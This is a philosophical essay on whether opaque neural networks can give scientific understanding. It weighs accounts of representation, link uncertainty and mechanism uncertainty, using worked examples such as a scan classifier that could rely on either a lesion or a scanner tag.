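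In the table, the trial is evidence about *E* alone, but sometimes it will also be evidence about *R*. If *F* makes a difference to *Y*, *F* is probably correlated with *Y* in the data, and a network trained to predict *Y* is more likely to have learned it. Suppose the user's initial probability that both claims are true is 0.40 instead of 0.30. The probability of *R* is then 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, if *E* is true, and 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, if *E* is false. If the trial raises P(*E*) to 0.98 and affects the probability of *R* only through *E*, P(*R*) rises from 0.50 to about 0.66 and the joint probability rises to about 0.65.

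Inspecting the network can raise P(*E*) in a similar way. If a successful network turns out to rely on *F*, then *F* presumably predicts *Y*, and features that predict an outcome sometimes help cause it.

If the two links are dependent, then, outside evidence about the world can also reduce representational uncertainty, which helps Sullivan's approach in a way that the simple multiplication leaves out. The size of the reduction depends on what we already know about the data, and it may be zero.

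### The lesion and the scanner tag

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, half of them from patients with a disease. Some scans show a lesion, and researchers want to know whether the lesion helps cause the disease. Some scans also have a tag in one corner, printed by a scanner that the hospital happens to use for most of the patients who turn out to have the disease.

The lesion appears in 90% of the diseased scans and 10% of the healthy ones, and so does the tag. Given a patient's disease status, the two are independent, so that among diseased patients, for instance, those with a lesion are no more likely than the others to have a tag. The expected numbers of scans are:

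| | Lesion and tag | Lesion only | Tag only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Healthy | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |

Suppose a lesion network outputs "diseased" whenever a scan has a lesion. It is right for 450 of the diseased scans and 450 of the healthy ones, so its accuracy is 90%. A tag network does the same with the tag and is also 90% accurate. The two networks give different answers only for the 180 scans that have a lesion or a tag but not both, and each is right on half of those.

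A researcher who trains one network and sees it score 90% cannot tell from the score which of these two she has. Testing it on held-out scans from the same hospital would not help her decide, because either network should again score about 90%. If she thought before the test that the network was equally likely to be relying on the lesion or the tag, she should still think so afterwards, so P(*R*) in the earlier argument stays at 0.5.

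The researcher then takes her network to a second hospital, which assigns patients to scanners regardless of whether they are ill, so half of all scans have a tag. If lesions accompany the disease there as they did at the first hospital, the lesion network still scores 90%, but the tag network falls to 50%, which is no better than chance.

Nothing in the training favours the lesion over the tag. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) cites Geirhos and colleagues for the claim that networks routinely come to rely on proxy features, or "shortcuts". He adds that once a network meets the training objective, standard training gives it little or no push towards a better-organised solution. In this example, there is even reason to expect the network to rely partly on the tag. Training usually rewards a network for being confident when it is right. The lesion and the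 tag agree on 820 scans and are correct on 810 of those, so a network that used both could be much more confident about these scans than a network that used either alone.

Such a mixed network might follow the two marks when they agree and answer at random when they disagree. At the first hospital it would get 810 of the 820 scans right and about 90 of the other 180, which is again 90%. At the second hospital it would score 70%. A user who believed that it relies on the lesion would be partly right, so representational failure can be a matter of degree.

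Researchers could test whether lesions help cause the disease without using a network. Surgeons could remove the lesion from a random half of a group of healthy people who have one, and see whether fewer of that half fall ill. A positive result would raise P(*E*) close to 1 but would not change P(*R*) here, because we already know from the scans exactly how well the lesion predicts the disease. Learning that the lesion is also a cause does not make it more predictive in those scans, or make the network more likely to have learned it rather than the tag. Evidence for *E* can support *R* when we are unsure whether *F* goes with *Y* in the data, as we were in the calculation that took P(*R*) to 0.66.

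The visit to the second hospital has the opposite limitation, because a network can stay accurate in a new place while its user is wrong about the cause. Suppose the lesion is just a scar the disease leaves behind. It would then accompany the disease at both hospitals, and the lesion network would score 90% at both, but removing lesions would not protect anyone from the disease.

If we leave out the mixed network, there are four combinations. In all four, the network scores 90% at the first hospital, and the user believes that the network relies on the lesion and that the lesion helps cause the disease.

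| | The lesion helps to bring on the disease (*E* is true) | The lesion is only a scar (*E* is false) |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on the lesion (*R* is true) | The user is right on both points, and the network's reliance on the lesion shows a cause at work. Accuracy at the second hospital is 90%, and removing lesions prevents some cases. | The user is right about the network and wrong about the disease. Accuracy at the second hospital is 90%, but removing lesions prevents nothing. |
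| The network relies on the tag (*R* is false) | The user is right about the disease, but the network gives her no reason to think so. Accuracy at the second hospital is 50%, although removing lesions prevents some cases. | The user is wrong on both points. Accuracy at the second hospital is 50%, and removing lesions prevents nothing. |

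## The dispute over what it takes for a network to represent

Philosophers disagree about what representation requires, and how much representational uncertainty a network leaves us with depends on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes at least five problems discussed under the name "scientific representation". Nguyen and Frigg separate two that are easy to confuse: what makes a model represent its target at all, and what makes it do so accurately. In one of their examples, a shipbuilder without plans of a ship uses an empty barrel as a model of it. When she sees the ship, she realises the barrel has the wrong shape. They say the barrel represented the ship all along, but inaccurately.

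Representation in this sense is easy to establish. The zoologist can declare that the fortieth unit stands for muzzle shape, just as the shipbuilder chose her barrel, but this won't help her if the unit responds to snow. She needs to know whether she can rely on the unit to learn about muzzles, and the accounts below differ over what would entitle her to do so.

### Resemblance

On the similarity view, a model represents its target by resembling it, and the resemblance comes in degrees. In Duede's example, a scale model of a bridge might have the same number of parts as the bridge. It would be more similar if the parts also had the same relative sizes and positions, and more similar still if they were made of the same materials. Not every part has to match. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), describes Michael Weisberg's version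 of the view, in which a model's users specify which of its parts correspond to which parts of the target.

The similarity view is attractive because it explains why we can learn from models. A shipbuilder can learn something about the drag on a ship from the drag on a small hull in a towing tank because the two hulls have the same shape. She can also measure both hulls to check the resemblance before she runs any experiment.

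Neural networks do badly by this standard. A mole reaches the skin classifier's first layer as 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 colour values, and the calculations that follow don't resemble anything that happens in skin. Sullivan points out that if representing requires similarity, networks may fail to help us understand the world even if their opacity does no harm, because they don't represent it. She rejects this conclusion.

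A defender of the similarity view need not go that far. A dermatologist who makes a diagnosis from a printed photograph also looks at something very unlike skin. The photograph only needs to preserve the properties that matter, such as the mole's outline and the distribution of its colours. Researchers could test whether shrinking the pictures preserves these properties by checking whether dermatologists make worse diagnoses from the small versions. On the similarity view, finding no decline would reduce representational uncertainty about the data. To reduce it for an internal feature, the zoologist would have to show that the unit's activation varies with muzzle shape across many animals and backgrounds.

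### A key instead of a likeness

Nguyen (2019) argues in *It's Not a Game* that a model can be accurate without being similar to its target if its users interpret it appropriately. Sullivan relies on this argument to answer Tamir and Shech, and she repeats Nguyen's example of an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama and a copy with the colours inverted.

Suppose each colour value is a number from 0 to 255. Inversion replaces a value *v* with 255 − *v*, so a dark suit with the value 30 becomes a pale one with the value 225. The inverted picture has the same content as the ordinary photograph, although it looks less like Obama and needs a different key. Someone who knows about the inversion can subtract 225 from 255 to get 30, so she can learn exactly the same things from either picture. Someone who doesn't know about it will think that Obama wore a pale suit.

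A key in this sense is a rule for turning facts about a model into claims about its target. Frigg and Nguyen, in *The Turn of the Valve*, make it part of their DEKI account (denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation). They illustrate the account with the Phillips–Newlyn machine, which models an economy with water flowing through tanks and pipes. The machine denotes an economy and exemplifies certain properties, such as the water level in a tank, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them. The key turns the water level into an amount of money, which the user imputes to the economy. Philosophers are still developing this approach. *Representation and Artefactualism* defends a view that relies on "de-idealisation functions" rather than similarity, and the term seems to cover the subtraction that recovers Obama's suit.

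Nguyen's key for Schelling's board weakens the model's result. It translates the inevitable segregation on the board into a city's susceptibility to segregation, and the board's exact threshold into a weak preference for neighbours of one's own race. The resulting claim about the city can be true even though no real city is a grid on which moving house costs nothing.

Sullivan treats the melanoma photographs in the same way as the inverted portrait. She suggests that the right key would include one function to reverse the resizing and another to turn the arrays of numbers back into a picture. Turning the numbers back into a picture loses nothing, but no function can restore the details lost in shrinking. Suppose a program shrinks a picture by replacing each block of four pixels with their average. A striped block with the values 0, 200, 0 and 200 and a plain block with four values of 100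 both become 100, so no key can recover the original block from the average.

We can still truthfully say that each block had an average brightness of 100. So on the interpretive view, a picture that loses detail need not misrepresent its subject, though the loss limits what we can claim from the picture. This seems to be the best way to settle the dispute about resizing. Sullivan is right that a loss of likeness does not matter in itself, but Tamir and Shech are right to worry if the diagnosis depends on the stripes.

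### Sullivan's two-step key

Sullivan thinks a network needs a two-step key to represent its target. An interpretability method first translates the weights into features that people can understand, and a further function then connects these features to the target. Her examples of what interpretability methods produce include attention maps, which highlight parts of the input, and SHAP values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs.

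With the skin classifier, the interpretability method might show that certain differences in pigment contributed most to the network's classification of one mole as a melanoma. The further function would turn this into the claim that such differences can indicate melanoma in real patients. The function weakens the result in the same two ways as Nguyen's key for Schelling's board, moving from a definite classification to a susceptibility and from one mole to moles in general.

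Either step can go wrong. A map that highlights part of a photograph doesn't show which feature of that part mattered. If the map highlights a wolf's head and the strip of snow behind it, the zoologist may write down "muzzle" when a different feature mattered, and she will then connect the wrong feature to wolves.

In her reply to Tamir and Shech, Sullivan describes a case in which the mistake comes later. Medical researchers built a network to estimate the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. It was highly accurate, but it classified patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk was low only because of how hospitals were already treating them. This result was misleading because the researchers also wanted the network to help them plan treatment. Sullivan says the model had found a real empirical link but did not represent the target of interest. In terms of keys, it is correct to translate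 the output as "low risk under the usual treatment" but dangerous to translate it as "needs less treatment". Studying the network's use of asthma more closely would not have revealed the mistake, because the researchers also had to know how hospitals treat these patients.

On the interpretive view, removing representational uncertainty means having a key and good evidence that it is the right one. This can be difficult because a wrong key may work quite well. At the first hospital in the earlier example, 500 scans had a scanner tag, and 410 of them showed a lesion. If a researcher took a unit that detects the tag to stand for the lesion, she would be right about 82% of the scans that activated the unit. At the second hospital, where tags are unrelated to illness, she would be right about only 50% of them, assuming that half the patients there are ill. The correct key, on which the unit stands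 for the tag, would work every time at both hospitals. So she should test a key on scans that have one of the possible features but not the other.

Sullivan concedes that we may not know the right key for a given network and target, and that this may be where opacity starts to matter. She also notes that the interpretability method is itself an idealized model, which could misrepresent the network it is supposed to explain. She reasonably wants to keep these problems separate from the question of whether networks can represent anything at all. But her concession matters a great deal for representational uncertainty, because the zoologist, unlike Schelling, can't stipulate her key and has to discover it. Until she does, the existence of a correct key doesn't help her learn anything about wolves.

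### Idealization failure

Sullivan also offers an alternative for people who reject the interpretive view. She proposes that complex or opaque models fail to help us understand the world because their idealizations have failed. An idealization is a simplification or distortion, such as Schelling's assumption that moving house is free. On her proposal, we can evaluate a network without first deciding whether it represents its target.

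She finds idealizations throughout the process of building and using a network. They can come from its architecture, the preparation of the data, training, or the proxy features it ends up using. They can also arise when people apply the network to unfamiliar data or try to explain its outputs.

Some of her examples are more convincing than others. She says that using a fully connected network, in which each unit receives the outputs of every unit in the previous layer, means assuming that the inputs are causally independent. This seems too strong, since the hidden units combine the inputs and can learn how they interact. A safer claim is that the design includes no information about which inputs depend on which. Calling a proxy feature an idealization also seems odd, since nobody decides that a network should identify wolves by the snow.

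Sullivan leaves a full account of idealization failure for later work, but she mentions some existing ideas that might help. One, from Michael Strevens, is that an idealization succeeds if it distorts only things that make no difference to the phenomenon. By this standard, shrinking the photographs is harmless if the lost details don't help distinguish melanomas from other moles.

The standard is harder to apply to what a network has learned. A researcher has to find out that the network relies on the scanner tag before she can ask whether this idealization distorts anything important, so she still has to reduce representational uncertainty first. The tests Sullivan suggests for spurious correlations (those that don't reflect a real connection) could reduce some of that uncertainty.

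Sullivan thinks a network can still provide a how-possibly explanation, as toy models do, if its link to its target remains in doubt. But *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* challenges the usual defence of toy models, that they support claims about what is possible insofar as they are credible. This defence would be even harder to use for networks. We can judge whether people might plausibly follow Schelling's rule, but we can't judge a network's rule in this way if we don't know what it is.

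### Whole networks and their parts

Duede agrees with Sullivan that networks are like highly idealized models, but he is more cautious about interpreting what happens inside them. He argues that a network as a whole represents a real target, because the numbers in its input and output layers correspond to things in the world, such as a person's height in centimetres. But he thinks we have no general warrant for saying that particular units, layers or weights represent particular aspects of the target.

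He places models on a scale from highly idealized to fine-grained. The more fine-grained a model is, the more of its parts we can interpret in terms of the target. A linear regression is close to the fine-grained end. For example, someone might predict house prices with this equation:

*price* = 20,000 + 3,000 × *floor area in square metres* − 500 × *age in years*

The 3,000 is the difference in predicted price between two houses of the same age when one is a square metre larger. A neural network trained on the same data might make better predictions, but we usually could not say what any one of its weights meant.

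Duede thinks scientists sometimes claim to find much more meaning in hidden layers than is justified. He discusses a network that predicts a material's formation enthalpy, the change in heat content when the material forms from its elements. When the network's builders examined the activations, they saw that the first layer grouped elements by position in the periodic table, while later layers seemed more related to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry.

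Duede replies that they assumed what they needed to show. Each layer performs a mathematical operation on the previous layer's results, but it does not follow that the layer combines simple chemical concepts into more complex ones. At most, each layer represents the layer before it. He compares this to a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which represents the painting rather than the orchard. Information about the orchard may survive in the photograph, but we can't assume that information about the original subject survives every operation in a network.

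This seems a little harsh. The network received only the elements in each material, not the periodic table, so the grouping is some evidence that it had learned something about chemistry. But Duede is right that more is needed. The builders would also have to show that later layers use the grouping as a grouping of elements, rather than something else that happens to accompany it.

Another possibility is that the network's concepts are spread across many units, which would explain why they are so hard to find. Duede thinks this makes single units even harder to interpret. If every weight helps to represent every concept, changing one weight changes what each unit contributes to all of them. Adding one example to the training data, or repeating the training, can change the weights. So there would be no reason to expect the zoologist's fortieth unit to have a stable meaning of its own.

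On Duede's account, we can fairly easily establish that a network as a whole represents something, because we only need to know what its inputs and outputs record. This doesn't help the researcher at the hospital, because the lesion network and the tag network receive the same scans and produce the same two labels, so both represent the target in this global sense. To find out which one she has, she needs reasons to believe that something inside it stands for the lesion. Duede insists that these reasons must not depend on already believing that networks have interpretable parts. He argues that we have no such reasons for networks in general, which leaves open whether someone could find them for a particular unit.

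Florian Boge is more pessimistic. According to Sullivan, he thinks the internal settings of a network have ambiguous meanings at best and no meaning at worst. Kieval shares these doubts. He notes that units often respond to a confusing mixture of features and suggests that individual weights may not mean anything. If so, it is a mistake to ask what an individual weight stands for, because there is no answer for research to find.

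Sullivan replies that a network can represent its target even if its low-level parts do not, as long as we can connect high-level facts about the network to the target. This seems right, since a newspaper photograph depicts its subject even though no single dot of ink in it depicts anything. But the zoologist may then have to look for a pattern across many units instead of asking about her one unit. Showing that the unit has no single meaning would also remove her uncertainty about it, though not with the answer she hoped for.

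### Building background knowledge into a network

Kieval argues that Sullivan's account does not fit the way people normally use networks. With a traditional mathematical model, scientists say what its parts stand for. *Smugglers of reference* illustrates this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which *r* is the growth rate of the prey and *m* is the death rate of the predators. An ecologist who wants to know what would happen if predators died sooner can increase *m* and work out the consequences. The zoologist can't investigate longer muzzles this way, because she doesn't know of any number in her network that stands for muzzle length. She can only put in a photograph and read off the answer.

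Kieval uses the phrase "the bare form of surrogative inference" for cases where a model gives a result and the user draws a conclusion about the target. He argues that the similarity and interpretive views both also require an established practice of matching parts of the model to features of the target. Generic networks are designed with few theoretical assumptions about the target, and their builders and users have no such practice. He does not think interpretability methods are enough to provide one, since they mainly explain what the network is doing and may not give people a representation they can use to reason about the target.

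Kieval then considers whether networks might do better on an account that doesn't require any special relation between a model and its target. According to Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, a model represents a target if it gives scientists justified answers to questions about that target. The scientists have to derive the answers from the model and interpret its elements in light of what they know about the target. They also have to show that this interpretation is relevant to their questions, justify their measurements, and ensure that no other facts defeat their conclusions. Kieval thinks that the users of generic networks can derive answers and can meet the requirements of relevance and measurement through their choices about data and design, but that they lack an interpretation of the network's elements.

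One could drop this requirement and say that a model represents whenever people use it to draw conclusions about something else. Kieval worries that this would make representation trivial. But he is reluctant to say that such successful scientific tools represent nothing, so he looks to how people design networks for another source of justification.

His main example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its builders designed parts of it around the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle cannot be longer than the other two combined. If amino acids A and B are 5 units apart, and B and C are 6 units apart, then A and C can be at most 11 units apart. A network without such a constraint might estimate that A and C are 15 units apart, which is impossible.

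The builders did not say what any unit stands for, but they used their knowledge of geometry to influence what the network would learn. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization". He thinks it gives scientists some reason to believe the network has learned real structure in its target, although further evidence could overturn that belief. On his view, people can therefore reduce representational uncertainty by choosing an architecture that fits what they know about the target, as long as they understand how that architecture affects learning.

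Similarly, researchers at the hospital who know about the scanner tag could crop that corner off every scan so that the network cannot use it. But this only protects against proxy features they have already thought of. A network that respects the triangle inequality can also be wrong, because geometrically possible distances may not be the distances in the actual protein.

Kieval accepts that the precise content of a network's internal features can remain inaccessible even when its architecture is well chosen. So his proposal gives us a reason to trust the network as a whole without identifying what any particular internal feature stands for. That may be enough for a biologist who wants to know the shape of a protein, but it is not enough for the zoologist, who wants to know which feature distinguishes wolves from dogs.

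Kieval's proposal also casts doubt on Sullivan's most favourable case, the skin classifier. It started out as a general-purpose network, and Kieval thinks off-the-shelf architectures provide weaker justification when people apply them with little regard for background knowledge. On his view, doctors' knowledge of moles would presumably provide stronger justification if it had shaped what the network could learn.

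## Two other diagnoses: the network is not understood, or the mechanism is not known

Kieval's proposal would let a biologist trust a network without knowing what its internal features stand for. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart think explanation requires more. In a 2022 reply to Sullivan, they argue that we can't use a network to understand why something happens unless we understand the network. Jensen also disagrees with Sullivan, but for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks we lack knowledge of the target, specifically of the causal mechanisms behind the patterns that networks find.

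### Räz and Beisbart's argument

Räz and Beisbart split Sullivan's position into two claims. The positive claim is that a network can help us understand a phenomenon only if the two are suitably linked. The negative claim is that we don't need to understand how networks work any better than we do now. They don't dispute the positive claim, and they point out that Sullivan's comparison of three equally opaque networks supports only that claim. If a gardener gives three equally shaded plants different amounts of water and the best-watered plant grows most, she learns that water matters but not whether shade does.

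Their case against the negative claim depends on what we mean by understanding. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the things in some domain are connected, and explanatory understanding is understanding why something is the case. Räz and Beisbart grant that networks can give us some objectual understanding, for example by revealing correlations. But they take Sullivan to be interested mainly in explanatory understanding, and about that they argue roughly as follows:

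1. To understand why a phenomenon occurs, we need something close to a how-actually explanation of it.
2. A network can reproduce a phenomenon for the wrong reasons, so it gives us such an explanation only if we know how and why it succeeds.
3. At present, we do not know this about neural networks.
4. Therefore, our poor understanding of networks limits our ability to understand phenomena by using them.

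In support of the first premise, they say that accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and hints for further research all fall short of explanatory understanding. They also doubt that Deep Patient provides a how-possibly explanation, since it shows how someone could predict schizophrenia from medical records but not how schizophrenia could arise. This seems right, because Schelling proposed a process that could divide a city, and nobody has extracted a comparable process for schizophrenia from Deep Patient.

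Sometimes we only want to establish that something is possible. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of nativists, who claim that children need innate knowledge to learn certain grammatical constructions from the little they hear. If a language model without such knowledge learned one of these constructions from similarly sparse input, that would count against the claim. But it would not show how children actually learn the construction, so Räz and Beisbart could accept the example.

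The pneumonia network that classified patients with asthma as low risk illustrates their second premise. To support the third, they criticise Sullivan's comparison between a network and a program that computes factorials. They consider a network that reads handwritten digits from 28-by-28-pixel pictures in which each pixel is black or white. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, such pictures. A short rule gives the factorial of every whole number, but nobody has one that gives the correct digit for every picture. The builders have only 60,000 labelled pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. The function the trained network computes gives the right answer for most of these, but is far too complicated for anyone to state.

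Räz and Beisbart also cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training pictures. The networks still learned the shuffled labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Networks of the same kind trained on the correct labels do well on new pictures, so they can't merely have memorised the labels. Räz and Beisbart say that nobody has fully explained this difference.

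Räz and Beisbart suggest that a better theory would help, because a network that provably performs well even in the worst case would probably not rely on spurious correlations. But this depends on which cases the proof covers, and such proofs usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. A proof could guarantee that the tag network from the earlier example will be about 90% accurate on further scans from the first hospital, without implying anything about the second. So the third premise is more useful in a narrower form that Räz and Beisbart also defend, which is that we often don't know which features a particular network relies on. They concede that someone could find this out about one network without a general theory of why networks succeed.

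They anticipate the objection that relying on spurious features is a matter of link uncertainty. They reply that if we know which features a network picks up and how it combines them, we know how it behaves for any input, and this is knowledge of the network itself. They conclude that we cannot cleanly separate link uncertainty from our understanding of the model.

In Tamir and Shech's terms, the doubt here is representational uncertainty. To discover that a unit responds to the scanner tag, a researcher has to look at both the unit's activations and the scans. So it is unsurprising that Sullivan describes the problem as a weak link, while Räz and Beisbart describe it as ignorance of the model. Räz and Beisbart don't deny empirical uncertainty, since they ask for a how-actually explanation.

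### How Sullivan could reply

Sullivan's reply to Tamir and Shech suggests that she would reject the second premise. She holds that a network only has to suggest an explanation for other researchers to confirm, which means it need not contain one itself. She does require users to know the algorithm's general goal. But she thinks that in practice they usually know enough about a network's main decision points to make opacity an "external problem", which they can deal with by checking the network against outside evidence and other models.

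For instance, a skin classifier might lead dermatologists to suspect that a certain pattern of pigment is an early sign of melanoma. They could follow patients whose moles have the pattern and see how many develop the disease. If the result were clear, they could accept it without knowing anything more about the classifier.

This is a good defence of the dermatologists' conclusion, but it gives the network only a heuristic role, which Räz and Beisbart never disputed. Even this role requires some knowledge of the network's features, because the output "melanoma" doesn't show which pattern to study. If the dermatologists misidentify the pattern, they may spend years following patients with harmless moles. To avoid this mistake, they need to reduce representational uncertainty, but they don't need a theory of deep learning.

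### Beisbart's conciliatory paper

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) tries to reconcile the sceptics with the optimists. He begins with a "simple setting" in which a scientist trains a network and uses it to make a prediction. She can interpret the input and the output, but she knows little about what happens in between. Beisbart asks whether she understands why the predicted event occurs. He says she would have to accept, with some justification, an explanation that is correct in its main respects. She would also have to be able to reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if conditions had been slightly different.

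His example is a set of weather networks that Weyn and colleagues built with almost no meteorological knowledge. Their predictions were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Beisbart reconstructs the inference that such a network makes as an argument:

- The input correctly describes the atmosphere at one time.
- The atmosphere later depends on its earlier state in the way given by *f*, the function that the network computes.
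- Therefore, the output correctly describes the atmosphere at the later time.

The second premise contains everything the network has learned, but it does not obviously state a law, a cause or a mechanism. Nobody could follow every step of a conventional weather simulation either, but its builders know it contains the Navier–Stokes equations, which are laws of fluid motion that help explain the weather. The network is not known to contain any such laws. Perhaps someone could break *f* down into laws, but until then the scientist has no explanation to accept or reason with.

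Scientists have occasionally done this. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and found that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network so that certain connections represented forces, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He adds that finding an explanatory quantity inside a network is not enough, because the network must also use that quantity to make its predictions.

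Beisbart thinks low link uncertainty does not solve the problem. We may have strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations and still not know whether it contains anything that could count as an explanation. This doubt is partly representational, but knowing what the network relies on may not settle it. A researcher might know that her network relies on the lesion and still have no explanation of the disease, because "patients with this lesion usually have the disease" does not give a cause. If the network does contain a possible explanation, we can then ask whether it is the actual one, which is a matter of empirical uncertainty. Beisbart thinks this second doubt may be part of link uncertainty, but finds Sullivan's definition unclear on the point.

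### Learning from many runs

Beisbart is more optimistic about researchers who run a model many times with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger, for example, studied a model trained on monthly temperatures and on forcing, which is roughly the change in the net flow of energy into the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included the forcing from human activity. It was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but Beisbart says networks could produce similar results.

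This applies John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If an outcome occurs with a factor and not without it, and nothing else relevant changes, the factor is at least part of the cause. Beisbart accepts that researchers can use networks in this way to infer information that belongs in an explanation, even without detailed knowledge of the network's internal workings, which is a considerable concession to Sullivan.

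He attaches two conditions. The network must accurately track the connection between the factor and the outcome, and no other cause may change along with the factor. Networks trained on only a few variables can easily fail the second condition. For example, a network might predict crop yields from rainfall alone in a region where wet years are also cloudy. Increasing the rainfall in the input might lower the predicted yield, but the lack of sunlight could be responsible. A farmer who irrigated her fields under a clear sky might get a larger harvest. Researchers need to know a good deal about the causes beforehand to rule out such cases. Even when the method succeeds, it identifies one partial cause and not the steps by which that cause has its effect.

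Researchers can ignore the inside of the network here because each input already has a meaning. The climate researchers could remove human forcing because forcing was one of their variables. The zoologist has no variable for muzzle length, only pixels. If she edited her photographs to make the muzzles longer, she would also change shadows and outlines, and she would have to find out which change had affected the output. So Beisbart's method avoids representational uncertainty about internal features only when the feature of interest is already an input. Even then, the measurements must represent what the researchers think they represent.

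### Networks as phenomenological models

Jensen thinks Sullivan overstates the role of networks in explanation. In place of Sullivan's analogy with toy models such as Schelling's, she proposes that we see networks as phenomenological models, which describe how observed quantities depend on one another without explaining why.

A classic example is the formula that Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published in 1885. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. Physicists had measured four of these in the visible range, at about 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres. Balmer found that one formula gave all four:

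*wavelength in nanometres* = 364.56 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4), with *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6

For *n* = 3, this is 364.56 × 9/5, or about 656.2. The formula also worked for lines Balmer had not known about, such as one near 397 nanometres (*n* = 7). But he could not explain why hydrogen followed it. In 1913, Niels Bohr proposed that an electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, and that the atom gives off light when the electron drops from one level to a lower one. The *n* in Balmer's formula turned out to be the number of the level the electron starts from when it drops to the second level.

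For 28 years, then, physicists had excellent evidence for a dependency but did not know the mechanism behind it. Jensen thinks we are in a similar position with networks. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and says that models that are already empirically grounded come with it rather than with link uncertainty. Schelling's checkerboard model, by contrast, had a mechanism but no evidence for it.

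In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) give a related account, describing a trained model as a curve fitted to data. If the model relates cancer risk to age alone, we can draw the curve on paper. With thousands of features we can't, because the curve lies in a space with thousands of dimensions. The curve is also nonlinear, so no simple weighted sum of the features describes it. They think these are the only relevant differences between such a model and an ordinary regression.

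They also distinguish building a model from using it. People can build a network with little theory about its subject, but they need background knowledge to interpret it and apply it in a particular field. In a revised version, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) describe building such models as "mostly indifferent" to this kind of theory. This makes Jensen's comparison more plausible, since Balmer also found his formula without a theory of the atom.

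However, Balmer's readers could see which dependency he had found. His short formula related a wavelength to a whole number, which at that point only numbered the spectral lines. A network may predict equally well without anyone being able to see which features its predictions depend on. Termine and colleagues note that people sometimes construct a model's features by hand, while large modern networks mostly derive their own. A zoologist who entered the ratio of muzzle length to skull width would know what that number meant, but she wouldn't know what a feature derived by the network meant.

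A researcher who doesn't know which dependency her network found may look for the wrong mechanism. At the first hospital, the tag network depends on a connection between the scanner tag and the disease, and the mechanism behind that connection is how the hospital assigns patients to scanners. If she believes the network relies on the lesion, she will search for a biological mechanism instead. Mechanism uncertainty cannot cover this mistake, because she is wrong about the dependency itself. Jensen's term could at most replace the empirical part of link uncertainty.

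Calling a dependency "empirically grounded" also leaves open whether it holds in the target or only in the data at hand. The tag network is well grounded in scans from the first hospital but fails at the second. So we need to ask where a dependency holds as well as what mechanism lies behind it.

### Is mechanism uncertainty a third kind?

Mechanism uncertainty is sometimes empirical uncertainty. Wang and Kosinski said that their classifier supported the prenatal hormone theory, which is a claim about a mechanism. Doubt about whether that mechanism operates fits Tamir and Shech's definition of empirical uncertainty.

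People can also be confident that something has an effect without knowing how it produces it. Doctors knew that aspirin relieves pain long before John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. Balmer's case is different because he had not proposed any cause for his critics to doubt. Mechanism uncertainty therefore includes more than doubt about a proposed cause.

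It still seems best to treat not knowing the mechanism as a form of empirical uncertainty, but about a more demanding claim. We can claim that a feature goes along with an outcome, that it makes a difference to the outcome, or that it does so through certain steps. All three are claims about the target. Vane had to study what aspirin does in living tissue, and he could not have learned this from a complete account of a network that predicted pain relief. If we make only the first claim, as Tamir and Shech recommend, we can leave the mechanism unknown.

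*Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, uses the term "structural identification uncertainty" for doubt about which of several mechanisms produced a pattern. One reason to keep a separate name for this doubt is that even unlimited data on the same variables may not remove it. In the hospital example, 45% of the scans show both the lesion and the disease, 45% show neither, 5% show only the lesion, and 5% show only the disease. We would expect these figures if half the people developed lesions first, and 90% of them then fell ill, compared with 10% of the others. We would expect the same figures if half the people fell ill first and the disease then left lesions in 90% of them, while 10% of the others also developed lesions. More scans of the same kind would therefore not settle which came first.

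This problem is not specific to networks. The abstract of a talk at the University of Oslo compares machine learning models to phenomenological ones and attributes much of the problem to the datasets. It says that researchers must control and intervene on the input variables to learn a causal model, "as has always been the case". The same would be true of a regression with two variables.

Networks may still make mechanisms harder to find. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, quotes López-Rubio and Ratti's worry that molecular biologists who want the best predictive performance "cannot even in principle elaborate fully-fledged mechanistic explanations". According to Buijsman, the difficulty is that parts of these networks respond to complicated combinations of inputs that we cannot interpret. Biologists would then be unable to begin looking for a mechanism,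 because they would not know which features it was supposed to connect.

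## Whether confirmed predictions show what the internal features stand for

A researcher who doesn't know which features her network relies on could keep testing its predictions without looking inside it. If the network keeps succeeding with different patients, equipment and doctors, it becomes hard to believe that it relies on something incidental. This is a good argument that Sullivan's outside evidence can remove representational uncertainty as well as empirical uncertainty.

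Some invented numbers show how far the argument goes. Suppose the researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that her network relies on signs of disease in the lungs or on some proxy feature. If it relies on the lungs, it will pass a test at any new hospital. If it relies on a proxy, it has a 30% chance of passing at each hospital, independently of the others. Once it has passed at three hospitals, the probability that it relies on the lungs is

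0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.97

This assumes that every new hospital gives the proxy a fresh chance to fail. But some proxies may go along with the disease everywhere, because hospitals everywhere work in similar ways. Suppose the researcher gives these a probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.4 for the others. The result after three hospitals is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.82

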